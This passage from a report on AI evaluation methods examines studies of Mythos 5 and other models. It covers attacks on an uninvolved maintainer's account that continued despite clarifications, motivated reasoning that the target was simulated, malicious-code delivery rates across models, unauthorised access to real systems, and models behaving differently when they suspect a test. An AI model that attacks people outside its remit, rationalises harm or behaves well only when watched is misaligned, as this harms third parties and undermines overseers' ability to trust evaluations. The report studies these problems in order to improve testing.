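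Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation. During long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code and replaced misleading words such as "personas". They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the maintainer was not an authorised target, and that an attack would affect real people. Mythos 5 continued from each version for up to 50 turns, with simulated responses to everything it did. The researchers did 25 runs at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. They also used the same summaries to ask the model direct questions about the maintainer.

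After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. With only 25 runs, the true rate could be as low as 89%, but the clarifications are very unlikely to have had a large effect. When the researchers added a section that explicitly told the model not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

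The explicit ban therefore prevented most of the attacks, but the facts that made the attack wrong did not prevent any. One reason may be that the edited summary still listed the attack as a possible next step, though it noted that the attack would not lead to the hidden data. A model that tends to follow the plan in its own notes could still attack regardless of what it had concluded about the maintainer. Repeating the experiment with the facts but without the plan would show how much the plan mattered.

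### What stayed the same and what changed

The model's answers changed as the clarifications accumulated, but it kept taking the same actions. In most of this report's cases, a result that survives a change of prompt counts as the better one. Here the model's actions should have changed, because the edits changed what it knew about who would be hurt.

Comparing answers with actions resembles Campbell and Fiske's comparison of different methods for measuring one trait. An evaluator who used only the direct questions would have concluded that Mythos 5 would not attack a real person. The size of the disagreement also depended on the wording of the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether an attack would harm a real person, six of seven models said yes in situations where they frequently attacked, and the seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked. When they asked whether the maintainer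 was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between answers and actions.

Mythos 5's answers also changed as the attack went on. In the 25 runs with all the clarifications, the researchers asked it about the maintainer after every turn, and it answered more often in later turns that the maintainer was simulated. Another model reviewed the evidence that arrived during those runs. It judged that in 18 runs the evidence pointed against any link between the maintainer and the exercise, and that in only one run it pointed towards a link.

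Järviniemi and colleagues describe this as a form of motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They compiled 15 kinds of invalid justification from the models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 sometimes cited the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although the model was released in June 2026. The one-sidedness of these justifications is good evidence of a bias, but its cause is less certain because the researchers had to rely on the model's own text and had little information about its training.

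### Opposite effects of suspicion

A model that suspects it is in a simulation may misbehave more, because nobody would be hurt, and the test would then overestimate misconduct in real use. If the model suspects that its conduct is being tested, it may misbehave less, which would lead to an underestimate. Both effects make it harder to interpret a larger evaluation by Järviniemi and colleagues, in which eight models worked through 100 simulated security scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

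| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might have been more careful on a real network, but its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise as the prompt described them.

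The low rates of Anthropic's later models have the opposite problem, because those models mentioned the possibility of an alignment evaluation much more often than Mythos 5 did. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, while UK AISI cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised the test. Both explanations could be true, and separating them would require scenarios that the newer models take for ordinary work.

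Models can also be wrong about whether they are being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The prompts said the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to take misconduct seriously even when the model has said that nothing is real.

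### What the 96% figure measures

In December 2026, UK AISI published further results from its tests of unreleased models in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. 凤凰网 reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. According to a November 2026 article by Help Net Security, Anthropic's own tests also found more such suspicion in this model than in its other recent models, and Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

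A model can consider that it may be being tested without acting on that suspicion. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, cheema (2026) discusses a stricter measure from Anthropic. An investigator examines the model's internal states, and a judge then scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. The judge found this in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Each score is the judge's interpretation of a single run, with no second run in which the suspicion was absent. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

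The effect on predictions also depends on how often the model suspects a test during real use. Let s(test) and s(use) be the shares of runs in which it does so, and let m(suspects) and m(unaware) be its rates of misconduct with and without the suspicion. If the suspicion is the only relevant difference between tests and real use, the test underestimates misconduct by

(s(test) − s(use)) × (m(unaware) − m(suspects))

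Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and 20% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of tests and 1% of real uses, it misbehaves in 1.8% of tests and 19.8% of real uses. If it is equally suspicious in both, the two rates are the same, even if it suspects a test 96% of the time. There is little evidence about how often models suspect a test in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often a model showed awareness of a simulation in the company's internal traffic, but that figure concerns a different model and a different kind of suspicion.

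Looking only at the runs without suspicion helps little when there are so few. If the suspicion rate is 96%, only four of 100 runs are left. If the model behaved well in all four, its true rate of misconduct without suspicion could still be as high as 53%, at the 95% confidence level. Those four runs may also be unusual, for example because they ended before the model had seen much of the scenario.

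### When to average and when to report the difference

As with other changes of prompt, averaging over test-like and realistic presentations makes sense only when the difference between them is irrelevant to what the benchmark is meant to measure, as it may be for arithmetic. For misconduct, the difference is usually the result to report. A model that misbehaves in 0% of recognisable tests and 20% of realistic ones has an average of 10%, which hides how poorly its behaviour in the recognisable tests predicts its behaviour in the realistic ones.

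Some differences between a model's behaviour in a test and in real use are acceptable, as the practice network shows. To identify them, an evaluator can vary the target described in the prompt (an authorised practice target or an uninvolved person's system) independently of whether the request resembles an evaluation or ordinary work. A well-behaved model would adjust its response to the target but not to whether the request looks like an evaluation.

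| Target | Request resembles an evaluation | Request resembles ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised practice network | Help | Help |
| Uninvolved person's system | Refuse | Refuse |

cheema calls consistency across the columns evaluation invariance, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks for it. It also asks the model to act as if the consequences may be real, which is a sensible rule for a model that can't be sure. Mythos 5 failed in the replay by ignoring the difference between the rows. A single attack rate cannot distinguish that failure from one between the columns.

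The two factors are hard to vary independently in cybersecurity, because a practice network is itself a sign of a test. They are easier to separate in office work, where an evaluator could compare requests modelled on records of real use with obviously artificial requests involving the same people and potential harm.
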